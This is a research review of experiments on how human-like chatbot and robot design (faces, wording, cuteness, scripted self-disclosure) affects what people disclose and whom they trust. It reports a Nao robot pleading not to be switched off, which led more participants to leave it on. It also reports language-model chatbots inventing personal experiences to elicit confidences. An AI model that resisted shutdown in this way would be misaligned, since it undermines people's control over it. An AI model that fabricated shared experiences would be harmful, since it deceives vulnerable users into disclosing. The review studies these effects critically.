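Stock, Schlögl and Groth (2023), in *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?*, turned a survey into a text chatbot and randomly gave 178 adults one of three versions. Sixty people saw a slightly stylised photo of a woman, 66 saw a drawing of a robot, and 52 saw a plain circle. All three versions used the same wording. Four open questions came from Pickard and Roster: what people liked doing with their closest friends or family, what they most disliked about their looks, what scared them most, and why they loved a particular person. The researchers counted the words in each answer and rated its depth on twelve features, including shame, concrete detail and admissions of failure.

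The researchers had predicted that people would disclose least to the woman. The picture made no significant difference on three of the four questions. On the fourth, which asked about their greatest fear, people went into more depth with the woman than with the robot (*p* = 0.002) or the circle (*p* = 0.035), and gave longer answers. With 24 possible comparisons (four questions, two measures and three pairs of pictures), about one would fall below 0.05 by chance. Only the difference in depth between the woman and the robot would remain significant after correcting for that many tests, and only barely. Slightly more people skipped or dodged a question with the robot (10) than with the woman or the circle (6 each).

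One of the closed questions asked how often people had offered their seat to a stranger. Those who saw the woman claimed to have done so more often than those who saw the circle (*p* = 0.006). Stock and colleagues report this as a difference in disclosure, but offering a seat is flattering, so people could just as well have been trying to make a good impression. The photo may have made people more open about their fears and also more concerned with seeming polite.

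Kang and Kang (2024), in *Counseling Chatbot Design*, varied the gender, personality and visual interface of a chatbot that carried out an intake interview, the first conversation in which a counsellor learns about a new client. Neither gender nor personality had an effect of its own. The visual cue reduced both disclosure and the sense of companionship, although the effects also depended on how the features were combined.

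*Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues* (Chen, Li and Ham, 2024) reviews fourteen earlier studies, one of which suggests a reason. Sah and Peng (2015) found that human-like pictures on a health website made visitors more aware of how they might look to others, and that the visitors then disclosed less. People at a counselling intake probably expect to be assessed. Stock's participants were filling in a survey they had come across on social media, and a still photo may not have made them feel watched.

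Another study in the review, by Lee and Lee, found that a more human profile picture made people like a psychotherapy chatbot more but did not significantly change what they disclosed. A company that chooses the picture users prefer could therefore end up with one that doesn't affect disclosure. Only one of the fourteen studies varied the chatbot's name, and the finding that Chen and colleagues list from it is about the type of conversation, not the name.

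Later accounts also overstate the result about fear. Chen and colleagues list it as a general finding that people disclose more to a human-like chatbot, and Schlögl's (2023) summary of the study for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute is almost as broad. The data support this claim for only one of the four open questions.

### Wording, and mismatched cues

In their own experiment, Chen and colleagues varied both the chatbot's picture and its wording. They showed 248 people a video in which somebody with insomnia asks a chatbot for help, and told them to imagine being that person. The chatbot appeared as either a cartoon human or a robot, and wrote in either a human-like style ("What can I do for you?") or a mechanical one ("Please enter a question"). Viewers then rated how willing they would be to tell it ten kinds of things, including their taste in music, their health and their longest relationship.

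| Average willingness to disclose (1 to 7) | Human-like wording | Mechanical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon human | 5.36 | 4.05 |
| Robot | 5.08 | 4.47 |

Human-like wording raised the average by almost one point (*p* < 0.001), while the picture made no overall difference (*p* = 0.66). The wording had a larger effect with the cartoon human (1.31 points) than with the robot (0.61 points; *p* = 0.032 for the interaction). The two matched designs averaged 4.92 and the two mismatched ones 4.57.

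Chen and colleagues explain this through expectancy violation, an idea from the communication researcher Judee Burgoon. People form expectations of a conversation partner from the first cues they get, then judge its behaviour against them. A human face leads them to expect human conversation. If the chatbot then writes "Please enter a question", they are let down and think worse of it than if it had looked like a machine from the start, because they would have expected less.

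If expectancy violation explains the results, the cartoon human with mechanical wording should score below the robot with mechanical wording. It did (4.05 against 4.47), but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.065), and Chen and colleagues report that their hypothesis about mismatches was not supported. Burgoon's theory also allows for pleasant surprises, so the robot with warm wording might have been expected to score highest, but it came second. Expectancy violation is a reasonable explanation for these four averages, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that wording matters.

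Even the effect of wording is hard to attribute to warmth alone. The human-like chatbot promised targeted advice, explained a meditation exercise more fully and said that it might be boring. The mechanical one gave a shorter version and credited it to an online encyclopedia. Some viewers may have been willing to tell the human-like chatbot more because it seemed more useful. A better test would have kept the advice the same and changed only the tone.

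Viewers also thought their personal information would be safer with the chatbot that used human-like wording (about 4.6 versus 3.6 out of 7), and this statistically accounted for part of the wording's effect on their willingness to talk. Neither script included information about how the chatbot stored or shared data. If friendlier wording alone persuaded people that the chatbot would protect their information, that is a mild case of overtrust. But both ratings came from the same questionnaire, so people who felt willing to talk may have then rated the chatbot as safe.

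The best wording may depend on the topic. Sah and Peng, like Chen and colleagues, found that human-like language encouraged disclosure. Cox and Ooi (2022), also in the review, found that a formal style may do better for sensitive health information. People may prefer to discuss a diagnosis with a chatbot that sounds professional. Chen and colleagues' willingness score averages over music and health, so it cannot show whether the effect of wording differs between them.

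### Chatbots that disclose first

A chatbot can also be designed to share personal details so that users will share theirs. *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change* (Lee, 2021) describes in full a 2020 experiment by Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues that tested this approach. Forty-seven university students in Japan used a chatbot for three weeks. Every day it asked about their mood and what had happened to them, and every other day it added two sensitive questions, such as whether anyone had ever abused them. Two of the three groups also had small talk with the chatbot. In one, it made only general remarks about itself, and in the other it described feelings and experiences that the designers had based on a human counsellor's background.

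Two raters scored the students' answers. On the sensitive questions, both small-talk groups expressed more feelings than the group without small talk, and the gap widened in the second half of the study. The groups did not differ in how much factual information they gave. Students whose chatbot disclosed most wrote the longest answers.

The comparison with the third group is flawed because those students got neither self-disclosure nor small talk from the chatbot, so friendly chat alone might have helped the other groups. One student in the third group compared the experience to answering a survey every day. Only the comparison between the two small-talk groups isolates the effect of the chatbot's disclosures. In that comparison, deeper disclosures from the chatbot led students to write longer answers but not to express significantly more feelings.

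Some of the extra disclosure came from a sense of duty. A student in the high-disclosure group explained that the chatbot had shared its own experiences, "so I felt it was my responsibility to answer its questions seriously". This is the reciprocity Moon described, although the chatbot's disclosures were scripted.

Park, Park and Seo's *Self-Disclosing Chatbot* describes a cleaner comparison from 2025. Two chatbots gave students the same questionnaire about academic stress, but one first described worries as if they were its own. Students who used that chatbot named the causes of their stress more concretely. Its stress assessments were also within one point of the score from a standard questionnaire 94% of the time, compared with 86% for the other chatbot. This is one of the few attempts to test whether extra disclosure is accurate. However, the standard questionnaire also relies on self-report,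 so a student who exaggerated on both would count as accurate.

Language models can also invent a life story to fit the user. In *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot first asked people about their career worries. For one group, it then invented five characters with similar experiences, such as a computer science graduate who had struggled to get into AI research, and each user picked one to talk to. A second group got a chatbot that made brief, generic disclosures ("I've felt that too"), and a third got one with no persona. Among the 170 people analysed, generic disclosures barely improved rapport, while the tailored character raised it, particularly the feeling that the conversation was personally relevant. The researchers acknowledge that letting people choose their character may have contributed to this.

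They also had a language model score each message for depth of disclosure. With the tailored character, users disclosed something deep 62% of the time after it had done so, and 25% of the time after its other messages. With the generic chatbot there was no such difference (43% and 45%). Oh and colleagues conclude that the tailored character strengthens reciprocity, which is right as a description of the pattern. But users of the chatbot with no persona disclosed something deep after 38% of its messages. If *x* is the share of the character's messages that contain a deep disclosure, its users match that rate only when

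$$0.62x + 0.25(1 - x) = 0.38, \quad \text{so} \quad x \approx 0.35.$$

A character that opened up in fewer than about a third of its messages would have got less deep disclosure overall than a chatbot that never talked about itself. No one randomised which messages contained a disclosure, so a painful subject may have drawn deep messages from both the user and the chatbot.

A chatbot character's personal experiences are false, and whether that matters depends on the user. *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (Goel, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared replies that family carers of people with dementia had received from other carers online with replies from three language models told to respond like a peer. The models often captured the comfort of hearing about a shared experience, but they could also fabricate the experience. The study did not measure how carers react to such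 replies. Still, if a carer admits to resenting her mother because a chatbot claims to have felt the same, she has disclosed it on a false premise.

People may also feel less close to a chatbot when they are told it is a machine. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies with 492 people, using a procedure designed to make strangers friends quickly. Replies from a language model created more closeness than replies from people, but only when the researchers labelled them as human. Because this result concerns closeness, it is at best indirect evidence about disclosure.

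*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compared two chatbots over two sessions on different days. One presented itself as a companion that remembered earlier conversations, and the other as a stranger each time. When the first session was about emotions, people felt more comfortable disclosing to the stranger, which gave them a sense of anonymity. When the first session was about facts, people enjoyed the companion more. The companion sometimes felt intrusive if it had not first built rapport on safer topics. Advertising a chatbot's memory as a reason to confide in it may therefore make people less comfortable doing so in a first conversation.

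### Small samples and pooled estimates

In *Talking Like a Human* (2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Chethan Kumar had 30 people talk to either a neutral mental health chatbot or one with an informal tone, emojis and adaptive replies. Participants rated how willing they would be to answer questions of varying sensitivity. The average ratings favoured the human-like version, but no difference was statistically significant.

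A study of this size could hardly have found anything else. With *n* people in each group, the smallest difference that an ordinary test will detect four times out of five is roughly

$$d \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{15}} \approx 1.0$$

standard deviations, assuming two equal groups. The effect of wording in Chen's experiment was large by the standards of this field, at 0.76, and a study with 15 people per group would detect it only about half the time. For an effect of 0.2 the chance is under one in ten, and a researcher would need almost 400 people per group to do the job properly. The Delft result therefore rules out an enormous effect and very little else.

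*Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health* (Qin, Nan and colleagues, 2025) pooled 25 experiments, with 4,525 participants in total. The experiments compared health chatbots that used strategies such as empathy, small talk, humour or self-disclosure with chatbots that used them less or not at all. The results are in Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* with a correction for small samples.

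| Outcome | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| What users thought of the chatbot | 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.66 |
| Psychological outcomes, such as mood | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |
| Use of the chatbot, including disclosure | 0.11 | −0.05 to 0.26 |
| Health outcomes | 0.18 | −0.13 to 0.50 |

The category "use" includes both disclosure and people's intention to use the chatbot again, and its estimated effect is small (*g* = 0.11) and compatible with zero. In Chen's experiment, where ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.26 points within groups, an effect of that size would move the average by about 0.14 points on a seven-point scale. If the chatbot's style had no effect, a randomly chosen person with the more skilled chatbot would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the other group 50% of the time. With *g* = 0.11 this rises to 53%, and with an effect as large as that of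 Chen's wording it rises to about 70%.

Users reliably rate more personable chatbots higher, but it is much less clear that they tell them more. The average could hide real effects because it combines several strategies and two kinds of outcome, and only six of the 31 studies in the wider review tested self-disclosure by the chatbot. Qin and colleagues rated just one of the 25 studies as having a low risk of bias and 11 as having a high risk. The estimate for health outcomes is based on three studies, and it drops from 0.18 to zero without the experiment by Lee and colleagues.

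The effect on use was also smaller in more recent studies (*p* = 0.02). Qin and colleagues suggest that the novelty is wearing off or that users now expect more. Their search ended in 2023, so most of the chatbots in these studies were probably less fluent than current ones, and the trend may not continue.

The review by Qin and colleagues left out experiments on a chatbot's appearance, so its results don't cover pictures. Two other meta-analyses from 2025 differ in scope. Klein (2025), in *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses*, examines social responses to human-like cues in text chatbots. Social responses are a broader category than disclosure, so an average over them can rise while disclosure stays the same, as the difference between the first and third rows of the table illustrates. *Self-Disclosure and AI Conversational Agents in Healthcare Contexts* (2025) focuses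 on disclosure, using 21 quantitative studies to identify what encourages it and what psychological outcomes may follow.

### People in distress

Almost everyone in these experiments was doing reasonably well, sometimes by design. Lee excluded students who scored 13 or more on a standard scale of psychological distress. Oh and colleagues studied career worries, which they consider less risky than grief or suicide. They warn against assuming their invented characters would be safe in a clinic. Chen's participants only imagined having insomnia. Stock's participants were mostly under 36, and the average age in the studies Qin and colleagues pooled was about 30. Apart from Lee's experiment and a few others, people used the chatbot once or twice.

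The results for pictures probably apply least well to patients. Weisband and Kiesler found that answering a computer increased disclosure more among patients than among other people, perhaps because patients had more to fear from being judged. If so, anything that makes them feel judged again should also reduce their disclosure more, and a face that doesn't affect disclosure in an online survey could reduce it in a psychiatric intake. Kang and Kang's result suggests the same, although they tested a counselling chatbot on people who weren't recruited as patients.

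Warm wording is more likely to increase disclosure, since a distressed person seems unlikely to prefer "Please enter a question", but the size of the effect is unknown. People's stated willingness to name a favourite band is a poor guide to whether they will mention suicidal thoughts, and the finding about formal language suggests that a chatty style could backfire on serious subjects.

Self-disclosure by the chatbot is harder to judge. A lonely or frightened user may feel more obliged to reciprocate than a student in a paid study, and may have nobody else to ask whether the chatbot's story is plausible. In a later phase of Lee's study, the chatbot introduced a mental health professional with whom students could share their answers, and the students continued to disclose as deeply to the chatbot as before. If patients behaved the same way, a clinic could get useful answers without hiding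 that a person would read them.

Lee's chatbot gave only simple, general replies to the sensitive questions, including the one about abuse. One student in the high-disclosure group had hoped for advice and felt that "the chatbot did not care what I shared". The student had passed a screening for serious distress and could drop out at any time. Someone who had just described abuse for the first time might be hurt much more by the same reply.

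## Experiments on cute faces, bodies and voices

No published experiment seems to have varied only how cute a device is and then measured what people disclosed to it, which privacy settings they chose or whether they believed its false statements. Ihara and Nittono (2025), in *Effects of Perceiving Kawaii/Cuteness on Subjective, Behavioral, and Physiological Responses*, describe growing research on cuteness in psychology, engineering and marketing, but studies of cute robots have mostly measured how the robots make people feel and, less often, how people treat them. The chatbot experiments do not test cuteness, because they varied how human a chatbot seemed, and a cute machine need not seem human.

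### What makes a robot look cute

*The 'Aww' Factor* (Perugia, Ankersmit and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings of 251 robots from a picture database of robots with human features. In the study, 156 people rated how cute the robots looked and how the pictures made them feel. Another 152 people rated how much they would like to take care of each robot and how likely they would be to help or protect it. Each person saw about 50 pictures. Nao, a small humanoid that researchers often use in experiments, was among the four robots rated cutest.

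Robots that looked younger tended to be cuter (*r* = −0.64), with apparent age accounting for about 41% of the variation in cuteness between robots. Having facial features made a much smaller difference (*r* = 0.21, or about 4%). Perugia and colleagues think the shape of a face matters more than whether there is one, but the database records only whether a feature is present. Neither how human a robot looked (*r* = −0.10) nor its apparent gender was significantly related to its cuteness. A company could therefore make a robot look less human without making it less cute.

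Cuter robots prompted more positive emotions (*r* = 0.94) and a stronger wish to take care of them (*r* = 0.77). The correlation with emotions is so high that people may have been answering much the same question twice, since the same raters judged both cuteness and their own feelings, picture by picture. The caretaking ratings are more informative because they came from different people. Perugia and colleagues split the total association between cuteness and caretaking into three parts:

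$$0.62 = 0.27 + 0.14 + 0.21$$

Positive emotions account for 0.27 of the association between cuteness and the wish to care, a reduction in negative emotions accounts for 0.14, and neither explains the remaining 0.21. Emotions therefore account for about two thirds of the association, provided that cuteness causes the emotions and the emotions cause the wish to care. The study cannot confirm this order because it did not vary the robots' cuteness while keeping everything else the same.

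Individual raters also disagreed a lot about which robots were cute. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability was 0.225 for one person's ratings and 0.899 for the group's average. A manufacturer can therefore predict which robot a group will find cute without being able to predict whether a particular patient will agree.

Perugia and colleagues measured each person's tendency to anthropomorphise with three questions, including one about how far the average robot has consciousness. People who scored higher found the robots cuter and were keener to take care of them, but they also reported more negative emotions. Older participants and those with more empathic concern were also keener to take care of the robots. The researchers worry that cuteness could influence children and people with dementia especially strongly, as both groups anthropomorphise more readily.

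Their data give this worry only partial support. Cuteness affected the emotions of strong anthropomorphisers no more than those of other people and, if anything, negligibly less. The researchers could not test whether the same holds for caretaking, because the people who rated caretaking had not rated cuteness. The participants were online volunteers with an average age of about 34, and they looked at still pictures.

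Many cute products look like animals, and the database leaves these products out. *The prevalence and potential problem of cuteness in zoomorphic robots* compares the baby-schema features of robot dogs with those of real breeds, but its discussion of the benefits and drawbacks for users is speculative.

### Baby faces and ratings of trust

In a 2023 study that Perugia and colleagues discuss, Chen and Jia asked whether babyish robots look trustworthy. They first had 98 people rate the faces of 99 real robots. Faces looked more trustworthy when they were more babyish (*r* = 0.48), were cuter (*r* = 0.34) or seemed to show a more positive emotion (*r* = 0.54). When Chen and Jia put all three ratings into one model, babyishness and emotion each predicted trust, but cuteness added nothing significant. A robot that looks cheerful may therefore gain more trust than one that is merely cute.

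In the second experiment, they edited pictures of five robots to make a more babyish and a less babyish version of each, and 175 people rated all 15 pictures. Average trust rose from 4.68 for the least babyish versions to 4.82 for the most babyish. The paper describes a five-point scale, but some of its averages are above 5, so the scale probably had seven points. A difference of 0.14 is small on either scale, and the gap between the most and least trusted robots was about five times as large. Trust in one robot, Flobi, fell from 4.61 to 4.29 when they made it more babyish. Its designers had already modelled it on a little girl.

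The "cuteness" score in this experiment was the average of five ratings, including how friendly, kind and nice the robot looked. These items measure liking, so the experiment shows that a babyish face can make a robot slightly more likeable, but it cannot distinguish likeability from cuteness.

Other laboratories have found mixed results on trust. Song, Luximon and Luximon varied the size and position of robots' eyes and mouths in *The effect of facial features on facial anthropomorphic trustworthiness in social robots*, and people rated the faces with baby-schema features as more trustworthy. Berque and colleagues, whose work Perugia and colleagues also summarise, found that virtual robots with such features seemed cuter, less intimidating and more approachable, but no more trustworthy.

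People risk nothing by giving a rating of this kind. In Chen and Jia's first experiment, participants imagined looking for help in a shopping mall and rated how much they would rely on the robot. Someone who would ask a robot for directions might not tell it about a miscarriage. An investment game in which people can lose real money to a robot would be a better test, and researchers have already used one to study how facial expressions affect trust.

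### Caring for robots, and being filmed by one

Kawaguchi and Waller (2024) report in *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'* that mothers of more attractive babies are more likely to play with them affectionately, while mothers of less attractive babies tend towards routine care.

Feng, Yamato and colleagues (2025), in *Baby schema in human-robot physical interaction*, looked for similar behaviour towards robots, with dementia care in mind. They gave people five faceless plush robots to handle for one minute each, filmed them, and counted their caring actions. A more childlike body and an infant's voice increased caregiving and reduced unsupportive behaviour, although each further step towards realism added less. Designers can therefore prompt care without the big eyes that most people associate with cute robots. The experiment did not measure whether participants would tell the robots anything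 or believe what the robots said.

Reben and Paradiso's *A Mobile Interactive Robot for Gathering Structured Social Video* (2011) describes Boxie, a small box-shaped robot at MIT that drove around a research building and filmed interviews with the people it met. They designed it to resemble a lost child, with a big head on a squat body, large eyes set low and wide apart, and a childlike voice. It wriggled when stuck and hesitated at junctions as though it did not know the way. The camera was in one of its eyes, so people who looked it in the face were looking into the lens.

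Boxie asked people for help, then for their names and what they did there. It also asked them to carry it somewhere interesting and to dance for the film. The designers had it raise its demands gradually and share something about itself in return, partly so that people would not feel used. It collected 50 clips, about an hour of footage. In 30% of the encounters, people answered nearly all the questions, which took just over three minutes. Most of the others gave up within a minute.

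Boxie was not compared with a less cute robot, so nobody knows how many people would have talked to one. In a later survey, 80% of those who had interacted with Boxie said they did so because it had asked for help, and just as many said it looked interesting. Reben also gave the robot two scripts, one of simple commands and one with small talk. The robot looked the same with both, but more people finished the interview when it made small talk.

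The Boxie study also does not show that cuteness makes people overlook a camera. In the chatty script, the robot told people it was making a film for the lab's website. Ten people who had seen the robot and avoided it also answered the survey. Most of them suspected it of an ulterior motive, so its looks had evidently not won their trust.

Reben later built BlabDroid, a robot that looks like a cardboard toy and asks people personal questions. Dieza, in *This artist is teaching tech execs how to make devices more lovable*, reports that Reben was struck by how people opened up to it in ways they would not to a human stranger. That may be true, but Reben was comparing real conversations with an imagined one. Testing the claim would require having a human stranger ask similar people the same questions.

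### The robot that asked to stay on

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, tested whether a robot's plea could change what people did. The participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot that a hidden experimenter controlled. They planned a week's activities with it and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about its own tastes with half of them, and kept to the task with the rest. The experimenter then said over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot objected with half of each group, saying it was "scared that it will not brighten up again".

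| | Left the robot on | Average hesitation before switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Robot objected | 13 of 43 (30%) | 10.0 seconds |
| Robot stayed silent | 1 of 42 (2%) | 4.7 seconds |

The difference of 28 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 13 to 42, so the plea clearly worked on some people. Still, 30 of the 43 people who heard it switched the robot off. Some of those who left it on said they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next or afraid of pressing the wrong button.

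The friendlier conversation made people like the robot more, and those who liked it more felt more stressed after deciding whether to switch it off. But it did not significantly change how many left the robot on. People hesitated longest, 14.4 seconds on average, when the robot had been businesslike until it objected to being switched off. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional plea clashed with the impression these people had formed of the robot.

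Everyone in this experiment met the same robot, Nao, which is one of the cutest in Perugia and colleagues' collection. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the same plea would have worked as well coming from a grey box. The students also lost nothing by leaving the robot on. A lonely person might lose more by obeying a companion that objects whenever they try to end a conversation, but the experiment did not test that.

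### Does a cute device lower people's guard?

Home robots often combine a harmless look with cameras, microphones and an internet connection. In *Super cute home robots are coming*, Lacey and Caudwell (2017) argue that the harmless look makes people less careful about the other features. Cute robots seem weak and in need of protection, which makes the owner feel in charge. Designers strengthen this impression by leaving out limbs, speech or movement they could have included. Lacey and Caudwell cite the media scholar Luke Stark, who argues that people worry less about the data on a device when they feel warmly towards it. In a later paper, they added that a robot's big eyes may hide its cameras, and that the impulse to play with it may leave people no time to think about the terms of service.

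Ryan Calo, a law professor, argues that people bond with adorable things, but that a home robot is designed and controlled by somebody else. The Tech Policy Lab summarises his opinion article in *Human vulnerability to ‘cuteness’ could open door for robots, Co-Director opines* (2026). Stockman, O'Connell and Nottingham (2024), in *When it’s Cute but also Dark*, suggest that cute design in the game FarmVille 3 may be a dark pattern, meaning a design that steers users against their own interests. They analysed the game but did not test players.

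The argument needs several steps to hold, and researchers have measured only the early ones.

| Step | Evidence | Measured? |
|---|---|---|
| A cute device is liked | Ratings of emotion and friendliness, and caring behaviour towards plush robots | Yes |
| A liked device is trusted | Babyish faces get slightly higher trust ratings in some studies and not in others | Partly, and only as first impressions |
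| A trusted device is confided in | No test that varies cuteness | No |
| A harmless-looking device makes people careless about sensors and data | No test that varies cuteness | No |

Even the evidence for the second step is indirect, because the face experiments changed babyishness but did not change liking separately. Horstmann and colleagues made a robot more likeable through conversation, but this had no significant effect on whether people left the robot on. Liking a robot may make people feel bad about refusing it without making them give in.

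Joining the steps together is risky because a correlation does not pass along a chain. If *a* is the correlation between cuteness and trust, and *b* the correlation between trust and disclosure, then the correlation between cuteness and disclosure can lie anywhere in the range

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

Chen and Jia's correlation between cuteness and trust (*a*) was 0.34. If people also disclose more to robots they trust more, with a generous correlation (*b*) of 0.5, the correlation between cuteness and disclosure could be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.98, so people could disclose either more or less to cuter robots. If cuteness affected disclosure only through trust, the correlation would be 0.34 × 0.5 = 0.17, and cuteness would account for about 3% of the variance in disclosure between robots. The argument could still be right, because cuteness could affect disclosure in some other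 way, but separate evidence linking cuteness to trust and trust to disclosure cannot establish it.

The closest studies of disclosure compare very different devices. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) analyses what 114 people in three experiments told a Nao robot, a smart speaker and a person about subjects such as money, health and relationships. Nao is cute, but unlike the speaker it also has a face, a body and gestures, so a difference in what people told the two could come from any of these features.

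An on-screen character may not make people much more or less cautious. Rodríguez-Priego, van Bavel and Monteleone (2021), in *Nudging online privacy behaviour with anthropomorphic cues*, hoped that a character would remind people to protect their data by making them feel watched. In their experiment with 1,217 people in four European countries, neither a still nor a moving character made people disclose less. The experiment did not compare cute characters with plain ones.

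Researchers have also looked at whether people judge cute robots more leniently. An experiment by Lukin and colleagues, described by Chen and Jia, did not show that a cute appearance directly changed people's moral judgement of a robot's actions. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) set out to test whether people give more positive feedback to a robot with a cute face. The robot had either big eyes low on its face or small eyes higher up. If people do praise a cute robot too generously, they might also be slow to correct its mistakes, though giving feedback on a task is different from believing a false statement.

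The missing experiment could use the same two faces. A robot could ask every participant the same personal questions in the same voice, offer to store or delete the answers, and then make a false statement that participants could check. Measuring real disclosure to a robot is practical, since researchers have already done it in a study of privacy warnings in public places. To test Lacey and Caudwell's claim properly, the experimenters would also have to ask participants afterwards whether they had noticed the camera and where they thought the recording went.

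### Lower expectations and easier first contact

Cuteness might protect people from bad advice if they expect less of a machine that looks like a baby. In experiments summarised by Perugia and colleagues, Guo and colleagues found that cuteness made people more willing to interact with a service robot for entertainment or a friendly chat, but made no difference for financial advice or car repairs. Maeiro and colleagues, also in that summary, found that cuteness attracted initial interest in service robots but did not lead to acceptance, which depended on how useful people expected the robot to be. Built In's *Why Are Robots So Freaking Cute?* mentions research in the care of older people in which cute robots' suggestions were less welcome.

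A cute look can still help sales. In an online experiment with 284 people, those who found a voice assistant cuter were more inclined to buy it, but less so when they thought the service was likely to fail. This again suggests that people discount cuteness when they need a machine to be competent. It does not show that they reject a cute robot's false statements, because Guo's participants rated their willingness to interact and this experiment measured interest in buying, neither of which is a measure of belief.

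Low expectations could also make the privacy problem worse. A person who thinks a robot is too simple to give advice about a pension may also think it is too simple to record a conversation and send it to a company. That person might ignore the robot's advice but still tell it secrets. An experiment that measures only trust in advice could therefore make cute design look safe and miss the harm that Lacey and Caudwell describe.

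The argument for making machines cute in a clinic is that a patient who is afraid of a machine gets no benefit from it. The roboticist Brian Scassellati says in Every Goddamn Day's *Cute robots get used to them* (2016) that his team makes educational robots cute to get children past their first doubts about playing with them. Berque's finding that babyish robots seem less intimidating and the interest that Maeiro found both support this. None of these experiments tested frightened patients, but if cuteness leads one to tell a robot about a symptom that would otherwise go untreated, the benefit could easily outweigh a small rise in misplaced trust.

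However, people can stay attached to a robot after it has served its purpose. Every Goddamn Day also reports that a company called Catalia Health put robotic weight-loss coaches in patients' homes and came back for them after two months. The patients had named the robots and dressed them in hats and scarves, and did not want to give them up. There was no plainer robot for comparison, so cuteness may not have been the cause. Even so, a clinic that lends out such a robot needs a plan for taking it back.

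## Experiments on trust, advice and false beliefs

Someone who confides in a chatbot or grows fond of a robot may still not believe what it tells them. Three separate beliefs matter here: that the system is like a person, that its statements are true, and that it is on the user's side. A user might think of a chatbot as a friend and still check its advice about drug doses. A patient might trust a clinic's symptom checker to be accurate but suspect that it steers people towards expensive tests.

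Warnings about human-like design often assume that the first belief leads to the other two. Several experiments have changed one of these beliefs and measured the others.

### Human-likeness without extra trust

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, ran two studies with 3,500 people in total. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries spent about four minutes chatting in their own languages with OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday matters such as food. They knew it was a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim human characteristics. Even so, 68% rated it as humanlike, 90% as intelligent and 75% as conscious.

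The question itself may have helped to produce the last figure. When the researchers asked people to describe in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well it understood their perspective, and 22% its speed. A language model did most of the sorting and was only moderately accurate, but that can't explain such a wide gap.

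Ratings of human-likeness also rose with age until about 48, then fell, based on the published coefficients (0.058 / (2 × 0.0006) ≈ 48). The oldest participants therefore did not give the highest ratings, but older people who join online survey panels may differ a lot from those in care homes.

The second study had 2,400 participants, 400 in each of six countries (the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil). The researchers varied two sets of cues, design and sociability. One design used a human emoji, a name such as Alex, informal language and uneven response times, while the other used a robot emoji and a fast, neutral delivery. The more sociable version showed empathy and warmth and asked friendly follow-up questions, while the less sociable one was factual and task-oriented.

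The human-like design raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.20 points on a five-point scale, and the sociable manner raised them by 0.18. The two together raised ratings by 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.52), almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. By contrast, in the insomnia experiment by Chen, Li and Ham, human-like wording had more effect on willingness to disclose when paired with a human picture. Perhaps the effects of cues add up when people judge how human a chatbot seems, and cues strengthen each other only when people decide what to tell it.

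None of this significantly changed how intelligent, competent or conscious people thought the chatbot was. That may be partly because the ratings had little room to rise, since nine in ten people in the first study had already called much the same chatbot intelligent.

To measure trust in behaviour, the researchers gave each person 100 points that they could exchange for money. The person could send any number of points, *x*, to the chatbot, which received three times as many and decided how many, *y*, to send back. The person ended with

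$$100 - x + y$$

points, so sending points paid off only if the chatbot returned more than a third of what it received. People sent practically the same amount to the most human-like version as to the least (*d* = 0.002), and further tests ruled out even a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Self-reported trust did not rise overall either.

This is good evidence that a few minutes of friendly chat do not make people in general more willing to risk money on a chatbot. But the researchers had told everyone that the chatbot would try to maximise its own points, so the game tests whether a friendly manner can override a clear warning about motives. Users of a companion app get no such warning, so they might be more likely to mistake a friendly manner for loyalty.

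People sent more messages to the human-like version (*d* = 0.25), although it also wrote more, which may have prompted longer exchanges. A company could therefore get more conversation, and perhaps more personal information, from a design that leaves trust unchanged.

The results also varied by country. In Brazil, human-like cues made people more inclined to use the chatbot again, see it as a friend and say they trusted it. In Japan, human-like design without the sociable manner reduced all three. The evidence for these differences is weak because each country had only about 100 people per version, and about five of the 108 estimates (six outcomes, six countries and three comparisons) would reach significance by chance. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call these analyses exploratory, yet conclude that risk is not inherent to human-like design and depends on how the design interacts with culture.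 The pooled result supports the narrower conclusion that human-like design has no large general effect on trust in short conversations about harmless subjects.

The research provides even less evidence about vulnerable users. The participants came from the general public, and nobody asked the chatbot for medical advice or for help in a crisis. The researchers also excluded 1,212 people from the second study, about a third of those who took part, mostly for failing an attention check. Such checks are reasonable in an online survey, where some people click at random, but they may also remove people who are exhausted, ill or confused, the very people a hospital would want to know about. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call for research with children, older adults and lonely people.

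### Belief in a mind without belief in the answers

A company's description of a chatbot can also change what people believe about it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) divided 470 participants into four groups. Three groups each watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions, and the fourth watched nothing. All participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, from remembering things to feeling tired.

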